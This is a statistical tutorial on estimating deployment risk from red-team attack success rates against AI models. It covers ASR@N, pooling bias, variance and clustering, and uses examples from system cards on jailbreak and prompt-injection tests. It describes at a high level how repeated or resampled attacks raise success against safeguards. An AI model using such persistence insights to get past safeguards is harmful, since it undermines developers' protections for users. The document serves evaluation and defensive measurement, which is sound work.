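# Turning Measured Attack Success Rates into Deployment Risk Estimates: Bias, Consistency and Invariance with Small Red-Team Samples

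## The data and three properties of a good estimate

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it on purpose to find out where and how often its safeguards fail. The practice began as a search for individual weaknesses, but developers now also publish the share of attacks that succeeded, and regulators have begun to rely on such results, as Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. This share describes what happened in a test, while people deciding on a release want to know what will happen in use, such as how many harmful answers a month of traffic will bring or how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed eventually. Estimating these risks from test results is difficult because the tests are small and most of the formulas that connect a success rate to a risk are nonlinear.

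### From attacks to a table of counts

The tester starts with K prompts, each a harmful request that the model should refuse. AdvBench, a public set, has 520. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the tester tries each prompt n times, and each try is called an attempt. A judge, either a person or a program (often another language model), marks each attempt as a success if the model complied and as a failure otherwise. The result is a table of counts.

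An invented test will serve as the running example. It has 200 prompts with 10 attempts each.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Number of prompts | Successes contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |
| All prompts | 200 | 66 |

There were 66 successes in 2,000 attempts, a raw rate of 3.3%. Six prompts account for 36 of the successes, and 170 prompts had none. A prompt with no successes is not necessarily harmless, because one that works 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.95^10).

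Real tests have a similar structure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a test of 61 malicious coding requests and another of 110 web-browsing scenarios in which an attacker had planted instructions for the model to find. Testers ran each request and scenario 10 times. Against Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 browsing attempts succeeded (2.64%), all in 10 of the scenarios. In 21 of those 29, a safety filter had handed the session to an earlier model. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded. These results illustrate Kaur's general point that the rate depends jointly on the model, how testers elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even though the model stays the same.

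### The probabilities behind the counts

Each prompt has an unknown success probability, θ, which is the chance that a single attempt on it succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026), which is about benchmarks for AI agents rather than attacks, treats θ as fixed for a given task, so only the outcome varies between attempts. The average success probability, μ, is the mean of θ over the population of prompts from which the test set came. In the paper's example, a system succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest, so the mean is 0.35. A different mix of these tasks would give a different mean for the same system.

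The attack success rate (ASR) is the measured share of attempts that succeed, and ASR without a number means one attempt per prompt. ASR@N is the share of prompts on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. In the running data the single-attempt rate is 3.3%, but ASR@10 is 15% because at least one attempt succeeded on 30 of the 200 prompts. The gap can be much wider with more attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 attempts at each prompt and the other had one. A prompt with a success probability of only 1% yields at least one success in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

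*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms for the expected share, which is the quantity that a measured share estimates. The difference between the expected share and the measured share matters for everything below.

ASR@N concerns repeated attempts on the same prompt. Fresh-prompt risk is the chance of at least one success in M uses, each with a newly drawn prompt. This is closer to ordinary traffic.

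Feng and colleagues also give the usual model for counts like those in the table, the beta-binomial. Across prompts, θ follows a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α+β). On any one prompt, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. When α is below 1, the beta curve rises steeply as θ approaches zero, which suits a test in which most prompts never succeed.

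### Judging a rule by its average behaviour

The estimand is the true quantity one wants to know, such as μ. An estimator is a rule that guesses the estimand from data, such as "divide successes by attempts". The estimate is the number it produces, 3.3% in the running data. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the situation to a clinical trial. When 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive three years, that percentage describes the people in the trial, and doctors care about it as evidence about future patients. One estimate can also stand for more than one estimand. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, separates a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across a wider set of similar questions, though evaluators often report a single average without specifying which they mean.

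Statisticians judge the rule that produces an estimate, because the true value is unknown and a single estimate can't be checked against it. They imagine repeating the whole test many times at the same size and applying the rule each time. Bias is the difference between the average of these estimates and the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Mean squared error is their average squared distance from the true value, and it equals the square of the bias plus the variance. A rule with a small bias and low variance can therefore have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased rule with high variance.

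Three properties recur in any argument about which rule to use, and coin tossing gives the simplest case of each.

- An estimator is unbiased if it is correct on average over repeated samples of the same size: the share of heads in ten tosses averages out to the coin's true chance of heads.
- It is consistent if it converges on the true value as the sample grows: the share of heads in a million tosses will almost certainly lie very close to that chance.
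- It is invariant if estimating first and then changing the scale gives the same answer as the reverse: from seven heads in ten, an invariant method estimates the chance at 0.7 and the odds at 7 to 3, whichever it works out first.

None of these properties guarantees another. For example, the rule "look at the first toss and ignore the rest" is unbiased, since it gives 1 with exactly the right probability and 0 otherwise, but extra data would never improve it. Applied to the running test, it would discard 1,999 attempts and give a success rate of either 0% or 100%.

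Conversely, a rule that adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail before dividing is consistent but biased at every sample size, unless the coin is fair. For a coin that lands heads 3.3% of the time, the rule's estimate averages 11.1% after ten tosses, more than three times the true rate, but 3.35% after 2,000 tosses.

Maximum likelihood is the standard example of a method that is invariant but generally biased. The likelihood of a candidate value is the probability of the observed data if that value were true, and the method picks the candidate with the highest likelihood. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. This result has a probability of 26.7% if the coin's chance of heads is 0.7, and 11.7% if the coin is fair. The estimate is 0.7 because no other value makes the result more probable. The method is invariant because writing the candidates as odds instead of probabilities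 only relabels them, so the same candidate still has the highest likelihood.

The bias appears when the estimand is a curved function of the chance of heads. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice and uses the results to estimate the chance that two future tosses both land heads, which is p² for a coin with chance p. The maximum likelihood estimate of p is the share of heads, which is 0, ½ or 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. It averages ½, the true value. The estimate of p² is the square of that share, which is 0, ¼ or 1 with the same probabilities. It averages ⅜, but the true value is ¼.

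An unbiased rule for p² here gives 1 if both tosses landed heads and 0 otherwise. But unbiased estimates lack invariance. After one head and one tail, the unbiased estimate of p is ½ and the unbiased estimate of p² is 0, which cannot both be true of the same coin. The unbiased rule is also less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.188, all of it variance, against 0.156 for the biased one. Some estimands have no unbiased estimator. For example, the average number of tosses until the first head is 1/p, and no rule based on a fixed number of tosses estimates it without bias for every coin.

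### Straight lines, curves and Jensen's inequality

A plug-in estimate, such as the squared share of heads, comes from putting a measured rate into a formula as if it were the true rate. Whether this causes problems depends on the shape of the formula.

An unbiased estimate stays unbiased when the formula is linear, meaning that it multiplies the estimate by a constant and may add another constant. For example, the expected number of successes in 1,000 attempts is 1,000 times μ. If 3.3% is an unbiased estimate of μ, then 33 is an unbiased estimate of the expected number, because overestimates and underestimates of the rate are all multiplied by 1,000 and still cancel on average.

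When the function is curved, the errors no longer cancel. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function of the average if the curve bends upward, and at most as large if it bends downward. The square bends upward, so its plug-in estimate averages ⅜ when the true value is ¼. The chance of at least one head in two future tosses, 1 − (1 − p)², bends downward. With the same two tosses of a fair coin, its plug-in values are 0, ¾ and 1, and their probability-weighted average is ⅝, while the true value is ¾. Risk over repeated attempts on one prompt also bends downward, so its plug-in estimate tends to be too low, which is the worse direction of error for a safety figure.

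The inequality holds whether the spread comes from chance in a small sample or from real differences between prompts, which would remain even if the tester knew every θ exactly.

### Why ten attempts are few

For the square, the bias of the plug-in estimate is exactly p(1 − p)/n. With a fair coin, it is 0.125 at two tosses, 0.025 at ten and 0.0025 at a hundred. Other smooth functions behave in roughly the same way because, near the true value, a smooth curve is approximately a straight line plus a bend. Errors along the straight part cancel on average, which leaves a bias of about half the second derivative times the variance of the measured rate, p(1 − p)/n. Ten times as many attempts therefore gives about a tenth of the bias.

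At low success rates, this small absolute error can be a large relative error. For a prompt with θ = 3.3%, the true chance that two attempts both succeed is 0.11%, but the plug-in estimate from ten attempts averages 0.43%, nearly four times the true value. With 2,000 attempts, the average would be only 1.5% too high in relative terms. Red-team data usually have few attempts per prompt and success rates near zero, and both make the relative error larger.

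The 1/n rule is also less safe there than textbooks suggest. In *Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series*, Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017) expand the bias in powers of 1/n and point out that the coefficients depend on p and can grow without limit as p approaches zero. One of their examples is p ln(1/p), the term that is summed to compute entropy. At p = 0.001 and n = 10, the first two terms of the expansion give a bias of about 0.88, although the real bias cannot exceed the function's own value, 0.007. For functions that change more steeply near zero, the worst-case bias itself shrinks more slowly than 1/n. For the square root, it falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

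A red-team test has two sample sizes, the number of prompts K and the number of attempts n on each prompt. Suppose a developer measures how repeatable the attacks are by the chance that two attempts on the same randomly chosen prompt both succeed. The plug-in rule squares each prompt's measured rate and averages over the 200 prompts, which gives 1.41% in the running data. The unbiased rule averages the fraction of ordered pairs of attempts in which both succeed. This fraction is 56 out of 90 for a prompt with 8 successes in 10 and zero for a prompt with one success, and the average over all prompts is 1.20%. The plug-in figure is about a sixth higher. The plug-in rule is consistent as n grows, but it is not consistent as K grows, so adding prompts would not close the gap. With 20,000 prompts and still ten attempts on each, the estimate would have almost no scatter but would settle about 0.21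 percentage points too high, because every prompt's squared rate is too high on average and averaging over more prompts does not remove that shared bias.

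## Deciding which deployment figure to estimate

People use "deployment risk" for at least six quantities. Each has its own formula, and the bias in a risk estimate based on a measured rate depends on that formula. The table gives each quantity's formula and its value in an invented population where 90% of prompts have a success probability of 1% and the other 10% have a success probability of 20%, so the average success probability μ is 2.9%.

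| Figure | Formula | Value in the invented population |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successes in M uses | Mμ | 2.9 for M = 100 |
| Fresh-prompt risk over M uses | 1 − (1 − μ)^M | 94.7% for M = 100 |
| ASR@N | mean of 1 − (1 − θ)^N over prompts | 67.1% for N = 100 |
| Highest success probability among M prompts | largest of θ₁, …, θ_M | 20%, almost certainly, for M = 100 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold t | probability that θ > t | 10% for t = 10% |
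| Attempts needed to reach a target rate r | smallest N with ASR@N ≥ r | 59 for r = 50% |

Only the expected number of successes is linear in μ. Fresh-prompt risk also depends on μ alone, but it is a concave function of μ. The other four depend on how θ varies across prompts, so two populations with the same μ can differ widely on all of them. ASR@N and the share above a threshold are averages over prompts, but the highest success probability and the number of attempts needed are not averages, which makes them harder to estimate from a sample.

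*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines three of these figures for a developer who has tested hundreds or thousands of queries and expects billions a day. The first is the highest success probability of any prompt, which stands in for the most effective attack users will find and needs its own forecasting methods. The second is the share of prompts whose success probability exceeds a threshold, so it counts only prompts that work routinely. The third is the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one answer, and it can be high when the other two are low. If every prompt had a success probability of 0.1%, none would exceed a threshold of 1%, yet 10,000 uses would almost certainly include a success.

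In the running data, three prompts each succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, so the measured share of prompts with success rates above 50% is 1.5%. Shares measured at low thresholds are less reliable with so few attempts. A prompt with θ = 2% has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which would make its measured rate 10% or more.

There may be no number of attempts that reaches a target ASR. If 40% of prompts never succeed, ASR@N can't exceed 60%, however large N is. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on attacks by repeated sampling, reports a related measure, the expected position of the first success when the recorded attempts are put in random order. For a prompt with k successes in n attempts, this is (n + 1)/(k + 1), and the paper takes the median over prompts with at least one success. In the running data that median is 5.5 attempts, because 18 of the 30 prompts with any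 success had exactly one. The median leaves out the 170 prompts with no successes, so it doesn't estimate how many attempts a randomly chosen prompt would take.

### Fresh prompts and repeated attempts

Suppose M people each send one prompt, drawn independently from the population. Averaged over the possible prompts, each attempt fails with probability 1 − μ, so all M fail with probability (1 − μ)^M. The variation in θ makes no difference because each attempt has its own draw, so the averaging happens before the multiplication. For a known set of prompts, Jones and colleagues calculate the probability of at least one success as one minus the product of the separate failure probabilities, 1 − θ for each prompt. Averaged over random draws of the prompts, this becomes 1 − (1 − μ)^M. In the running data, 50 fresh prompts give 1 − 0.967^50, or 81.3%.

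Now suppose one person picks a prompt at random and tries it 50 times. The same θ applies to every attempt, so all 50 fail with probability (1 − θ)^50, and we average over prompts only after taking this power. With the same mean rate μ of 3.3%, ASR@50 can therefore be anywhere from 3.3% to 81.3%. It is 81.3% if every prompt has a 3.3% success probability, and 3.3% if 3.3% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do. In the second case, ASR@5,000 is also 3.3%.

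Expanding the formula gives ASR@2 as 2μ minus the mean of θ², so calculating it requires the mean of θ² as well as μ. ASR@3 also requires the mean of θ³, and in general ASR@N requires the means of all powers of θ up to the Nth, so the tester has to know more about the distribution when attackers are more persistent.

Real attackers may combine the two approaches. With N attempts on each of M fresh prompts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − ASR@N)^M. ASR@10 is 15% in the running data, so ten attempts on each of five prompts give a 55.6% chance, compared with 81.3% for one attempt on each of 50 prompts. Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more prompts never lowers the average chance of getting a harmful response, but it doesn't help an attacker who wants the answer to one particular request.

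### Why pooling overstates ASR@N

Computing ASR@N as 1 − (1 − μ)^N, where μ is the average success rate, overestimates it unless there is only one attempt or every prompt has the same success probability θ. The formula pools the prompts, treating each as if it had the average success probability. Because 1 − (1 − θ)^N is concave in θ, Jensen's inequality implies that this pooled figure is too high when θ varies across prompts. For two attempts, the error is exactly the variance of θ across prompts.

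Pooling can cause a large error with 100 attempts. In the invented population, a prompt with θ = 1% yields at least one success 63.4% of the time, and a prompt with θ = 20% almost always does. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives a true ASR@100 of 67.1%, whereas the pooled figure is 1 − 0.971^100, or 94.7%. The easy prompts are a tenth of the population but supply 69% of the successes. They raise the average rate, but once an easy prompt has succeeded, its further successes add nothing to ASR@100. Pooling also predicts that half the prompts will have succeeded after 24 attempts, when the true number is 59.

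The 94.7% is a correct answer to a different question, since it is the fresh-prompt risk over 100 uses.

Pooling makes the estimate too high, while the small-sample bias described earlier makes plug-in estimates from each prompt's own measured rate too low on average. The two errors may not cancel.

The pooling error is clear in real data. In the running test, the pooled figure for ten attempts is 28.5%, nearly twice the 15% of prompts that had a success. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With an extra safeguard on, 2.05% of the attempts succeeded. Pooling would turn this into a 98.4% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, but the attacker succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios, or 45%.

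Pooling introduces little error when Nθ is small for nearly every prompt, because 1 − (1 − θ)^N is then close to Nθ, which is linear in θ. A low average θ does not guarantee this, because a few prompts with high θ can account for most of the average.

The bias from pooling reverses when an attacker needs an attack to work every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt as broken only if all k attempts succeed, so the estimand is the mean of θ^k. Pooling understates this mean because θ^k is convex. For two attempts in the running data, the pooled figure is 0.033², or 0.11%, while the unbiased estimate from the previous section is 1.20%, eleven times as high.

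All of these formulas assume that attempts on a prompt are independent once θ is fixed. *Depth, Not Breadth* describes a case that broke this assumption, in which one set of attacks sent an identical text 100 times to a model with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, a setting that removes nearly all randomness from its choice of words. The attempts differed only through small irregularities in how the computer processed requests in batches, so they provide little information about how 100 real attempts would turn out. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each prompt by the number of attempts, then taking the median over prompts. Values near 1 mean that almost every attempt produced a different response, though this alone does not prove independence.

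### Volume, hostile use and severity

A red-team test consists entirely of attacks, while most real use is harmless. To estimate deployment risk from the test's attack success rate μ, a developer also needs the volume of use V, the share h of uses that are hostile, and the average harm s per successful attack. If hostile users draw their prompts from the same population as the test, the expected number of successes is Vhμ and the expected harm is Vhμs. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − hμ)^V.

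If a system gets a million uses a month and one in 10,000 is hostile, the running example's attack success rate of 3.3% gives an expected 3.3 successes a month and a 96.3% chance of at least one. If only one use in 100,000 is hostile, the expected number falls to 0.33 and the chance to 28.1%. The red-team data are the same in both cases and contain no information about h, the hostile share of uses, so the developer has to estimate it by monitoring real traffic or guess.

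Multiplying by average severity works only if severity and success probability are uncorrelated. Otherwise, the right term is the mean over prompts of θ times severity. Suppose that in the invented population a success does 10 units of harm on a hard prompt and 1 unit on an easy one. The expected harm per attempt is 0.11 units, but multiplying the two averages gives 0.26. A negative correlation like this may well exist in practice, since developers have reason to train hardest against the worst requests. Anthropic checked the successful attacks in its browsing test by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

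For persistent attackers, the exposure terms are the number of attackers and the number of attempts each can make. If A attackers each try one random prompt N times, the expected number who succeed is A times ASR@N. But the defender partly controls N. According to Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, real attackers seldom get many attempts at a target, because repetition makes detection more likely. Suppose the provider has a probability d of shutting an attacker out after each failure. The attacker then eventually succeeds with probability θ/(θ + d(1 − θ)). With d = 5% and no other limit on attempts, this probability averages 23.5% over the invented population, compared with 67.1% for 100 attempts without interference. An attacker who can open a new account regains much of that difference.

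### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing two measured attack success rates. The estimands, which are the quantities the rates are meant to measure, must be worth comparing (they call this conceptual coherence), and each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. In their framework, to specify an estimand fully, the tester must state what counts as success, which population the requests come from, what the attacker can do and how the results of several attempts combine into one.

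Their main example is the published comparison of 392 attempts with one. The study reported success rates of 0.89 for a method called Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for another called GCG, both against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. For each prompt, the testers drew eight Generation Exploitation responses under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising of the 392. They drew only one response per prompt for GCG. The study concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective, but its figures are close to an ASR@392 and an ASR@1, and the gap could come entirely from the number of attempts.

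To separate the effect of repetition from that of the settings, Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 prompts against two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses per prompt under each setting. The average single-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 under all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts (ASR@49) rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the success probability θ of many prompts and raised that of others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled in the mean but not in ASR@49, because a prompt with θ = 3% has a 77.5% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts. This shows that the average rate can stay stable while the risk from persistent attackers changes a lot.

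The same problem affects claims that an attack method beats sending the prompt unaltered, so the baseline needs as many attempts per prompt as the method. A survey of 17 methods gave each about 50 attempts per prompt but gave its "no attack" baseline only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the survey's 160 prompts, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged a success. The survey's best method had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they make it doubtful that most of these methods do better than repeating the prompt.

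Systems can sometimes be compared even when they faced different numbers of attempts. ASR@N cannot fall as N grows, so a system with a lower rate after more attempts would also have a lower rate if both faced the same number. The Opus 5 card reports such a case on a benchmark of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 3.1% for a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

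Even when two attack methods are compared at the same number of attempts, which one is more dangerous can depend on that number. Feng and colleagues tested two methods against GPT-4.1-mini, and the one with the lower success rate at a single attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts.

The population of prompts matters as much as N. Studies often rank categories of harm by success rate and conclude that a model is weaker on, for example, adult content than on crime. Chouldechova and colleagues object that nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts across categories, so the ranking may only reflect how the prompts were written. If the prompts in each category came from real traffic, the comparison would at least describe how often the model complies with each kind of request in actual use. Even when the estimands match, a judge that makes more mistakes on one system than on another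 can create an apparent difference where none exists.

### Which figures developers publish

Few developers have published enough to estimate ASR@N. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the safety documents of four companies in 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. Google and Meta showed no results for repeated attempts.

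The Fable 5.1 card reports attack success rates on a newer version of the prompt-injection benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The rates are 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% within 10 and 1.0% within 15. Anthropic defines them as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack within that many attempts, so they are ASR@N figures. For the older Fable 5, the rates are 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5%. Applying the pooled 0.6% to each of 15 independent attempts would have predicted 8.6% instead of the measured 6.5%, so the overestimate appears even at these low rates.

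These averages also depend on the mix of scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, but in 0.3% when it wrote code. Revisions to the benchmark can also change the result. The rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% in its own card and 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 card. Between the two cards, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the testers began running the models with certain safety filters on. A reader who took both numbers as "the risk within 15 attempts" might conclude that Opus 5 had become less safe.

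For its tests in coding and computer use, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. The first estimates μ, and the second is an ASR@200. Both are useful because ASR@N stops distinguishing between systems once it reaches 100%. A stronger version of the automated coding attacker succeeded in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and against Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning mode off, even with the extra safeguard. But it succeeded in 18% of attempts against Opus 5 and 38% against Sonnet 5, a twofold difference in the expected number of successes.

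OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5.6 are averages per attempt. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 3.77% of indirect prompt injections succeeded against the Sol version in the company's test environments, but this rate is not the probability of a breach in production. If real attacks resembled the test, a customer could expect about 38 of 1,000 different injections to succeed. For ten attempts at the same target, the rate only narrows the chance that at least one succeeds to between 3.8% and 31.9%.

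## Estimating the average success rate and its uncertainty

The expected number of successes is the only linear figure of the six, so a tester can forecast it with just an unbiased estimate of the average success probability μ. Such an estimate is easy to find, but its precision is harder to work out, because 2,000 attempts on 200 prompts give much less information about μ than 2,000 attempts on 2,000 prompts.

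### Why the plain average is unbiased

The usual estimator is the mean of the per-prompt success rates. The proof that it is unbiased takes two lines.

1. On a prompt with success probability θ, every attempt succeeds with probability θ, so the measured rate averages θ over repeated tests.
2. If the tester draws prompts at random from the target population, θ averages μ, so each prompt's measured rate averages μ, and so does the mean of all K rates.

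The result holds for any number of attempts n, even one attempt per prompt. The attempts do not have to be independent, because correlation between them makes the estimate less precise but does not change its average. The proof does require prompts from the target population.

It also requires that the number of attempts not depend on the results. Suppose a tester allows up to ten attempts per prompt but stops as soon as one works. For a prompt with θ = 50%, the measured rate is 1 if the first attempt succeeds, ½ if the second does, and so on, so it averages 69%. Counting only the first attempt on each prompt would remove the bias.

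If testers plan more attempts for some prompts than for others, the mean of the per-prompt rates still estimates μ, but total successes divided by total attempts may not, because it gives more weight to prompts with more attempts. In the running data, every prompt had ten attempts, so both calculations give 3.3%.

### Weighting by deployment shares

Testers often write a set number of prompts for each category of harm, and these numbers may not match each category's share of hostile use. A developer who knows the shares can multiply each category's mean rate by its share and add the results. This sum is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate because the two-line proof applies within each category, and adding unbiased estimates with fixed weights introduces no bias.

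Suppose half the prompts in the running test ask for malicious code. This half includes all 12 prompts with two or more successes and six of the prompts with one, for a total of 54 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 5.4%. The other half has 12 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 1.2%. The weighted mean is 1.62% if requests for malicious code make up 10% of hostile use, and 4.98% if they make up 90%.

The developer has to set the weights without letting the test results influence the choice. Weighting can't help with a category that occurs in real use but has no test prompts, and it can't correct for test prompts that differ from real ones within a category.

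### Where the variance comes from

Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the average from the law of total variance, conditioning on the set of prompts that the tester drew. The law splits the variance into the variance of the conditional mean and the mean of the conditional variance.

Given those prompts, the estimate averages the mean of their θs. That mean would itself change with another draw of K prompts, and its variance is τ²/K, where τ² is the variance of θ across the population. The attempts add further scatter. A prompt's measured rate has variance θ(1 − θ)/n around its θ, so if q stands for the population mean of θ(1 − θ), the average over K prompts has a within-prompt variance of q/(nK). The total is

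Variance of the estimate = τ²/K + q/(nK).

More prompts reduce both terms, but more attempts per prompt reduce only the second.

A tester can estimate the total without knowing τ² or q. The measured rates already vary for both reasons, so dividing their standard deviation by √K gives the standard error, the estimated square root of the estimator's variance. In the running data, the 200 rates have a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, so the standard error is 0.81 points. Treating all 2,000 attempts as independent gives √(0.033 × 0.967/2,000), or 0.40 points, about half as much.

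In the running data, the unbiased estimate of q is 0.0210 and that of τ² is 0.0110, so differences between prompts account for 84% of the variance. The table uses these values to predict the standard error of other designs.

| Prompts | Attempts per prompt | Total attempts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.26 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.75 |
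| 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.40 |

With 200 prompts, no number of attempts would bring the standard error below 0.74 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises testers to add attempts until q/n is much smaller than τ², since further attempts then barely reduce the variance. In his example, θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so q is twice τ². A second attempt on each question cuts the variance by a third and four attempts cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds. The ratio of q to τ² is similar in the running data, at 1.9.

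One attempt per prompt is the most efficient design only if prompts cost nothing to produce. If a new prompt costs c times as much as an attempt, the variance for a given budget is lowest at n = √(cq/τ²) attempts per prompt. For the running test, ten attempts per prompt would be about right if writing a prompt cost as much as 52 attempts. Making several attempts per prompt also helps a tester estimate risk over repeated attempts.

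The variance of a weighted mean is the sum of the categories' variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. The standard error is 0.33 percentage points for the 1.62% estimate above and 1.40 points for the 4.98% estimate. The second is less precise because it relies mostly on the code prompts, whose success rates vary far more.

### From the rate to a forecast

With μ estimated at 3.3%, the expected number of successes in 100,000 hostile attempts is 3,300, give or take about 1,600. This margin is 1.96 standard errors, which gives the usual 95% interval under a normal approximation, though other interval methods suit such skewed data better. The naive standard error would give a margin of about 780.

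The width of the range depends largely on three prompts, which had eight successes each and together account for 68% of the estimated variance. Without them, the measured rate would be 2.1%. Another draw of 200 prompts could easily contain one or six such prompts instead of three.

The margin describes uncertainty about the expected number of successes, but the actual number would also vary around that expected number. If each of the 100,000 attempts used a fresh prompt, the actual number would have a standard deviation of about 56. If attackers instead made 1,000 attempts at each of 100 prompts, the standard deviation would be about 1,050, because the total would depend heavily on which 100 prompts they chose.

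### Standard errors that answer another question

Some evaluators estimate uncertainty from the spread of scores across repeated runs of the same test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects that this captures the noise from the model's varying answers but not from the choice of questions. In the running example, the spread between ten complete runs would give a standard error of about 0.32 points for their average, less than half the correct 0.81.

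The smaller standard error is correct if the quantity being estimated is the success rate on these 200 prompts only. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly across the wider population of similar questions. A developer checking whether a patch has stopped 200 known attacks might care only about that fixed set. A forecast about attackers who write their own prompts requires the larger standard error.

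The balance between the two kinds of noise also varies by task. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Results varied more from question to question on word problems about simple tables, while repeated answers to the same question were less consistent on problems about the validity of logical arguments. Extra attempts at each question would therefore improve the precision of the logical-argument score more.

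Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove the within-prompt noise. Suppose the answer depends on a single yes-or-no token and θ is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, prompts with θ above ½ always succeed and the rest never do, which raises τ² from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single attempt at the normal temperature, so the variance is no lower, and the tester can no longer reduce it by averaging repeated attempts at the same prompt.

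The change can also bias the estimate. If the running test's measured rates were exact and the model's refusals worked this way, only the three prompts with eight successes would still succeed, and the rate would fall from 3.3% to 1.5%.

The choice of prompts matters less when comparing two models, provided both are tested on the same prompts. Miller recommends subtracting one model's rate from the other's on each prompt and computing the standard error of these differences. If the same prompts tend to be easy for both models, much of the between-prompt variation cancels. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 questions, for models that answer about half correctly. If the two scores are analysed separately, they must differ by 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

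### Clusters and effective sample size

The results of the ten attempts on a prompt form a cluster, a group of results that tend to be alike. The design effect is the true variance of an average divided by the variance it would have if all results were independent. If each cluster has m results and any two of them have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of a cluster's m results. If each result has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the sum has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the second term covers the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. This equals mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ], and the factor in brackets is the design effect. It is 1 when the results are uncorrelated. When they are perfectly correlated it is m, so the whole cluster counts as one result.

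For repeated attempts on the same prompts, ρ equals τ²/(μ(1 − μ)), which is about 0.34 in the running example. The design effect is therefore 1 + 9 × 0.34, or about 4.1. The effective sample size is about 490, meaning that the 2,000 attempts give about as much precision as 490 independent ones.

Published totals sometimes contain enough detail to estimate the effect. In Anthropic's browsing test of Fable 5.1, all 29 successes came from 10 of the 110 scenarios. The naive standard error is 0.48 points, but the correct figure is between 0.80 and 1.30 points, depending on how the successes were divided among those 10 scenarios.

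Prompts can form clusters too. Kaur notes that benchmark writers often generate many prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. If the running test's 200 prompts came from 20 templates, with ten prompts each and a correlation of 0.1 between the measured rates of prompts from the same template, the standard error would rise from 0.81 to 1.11 points. Adding more paraphrases of those 20 templates could never raise the effective number of prompts above 200.

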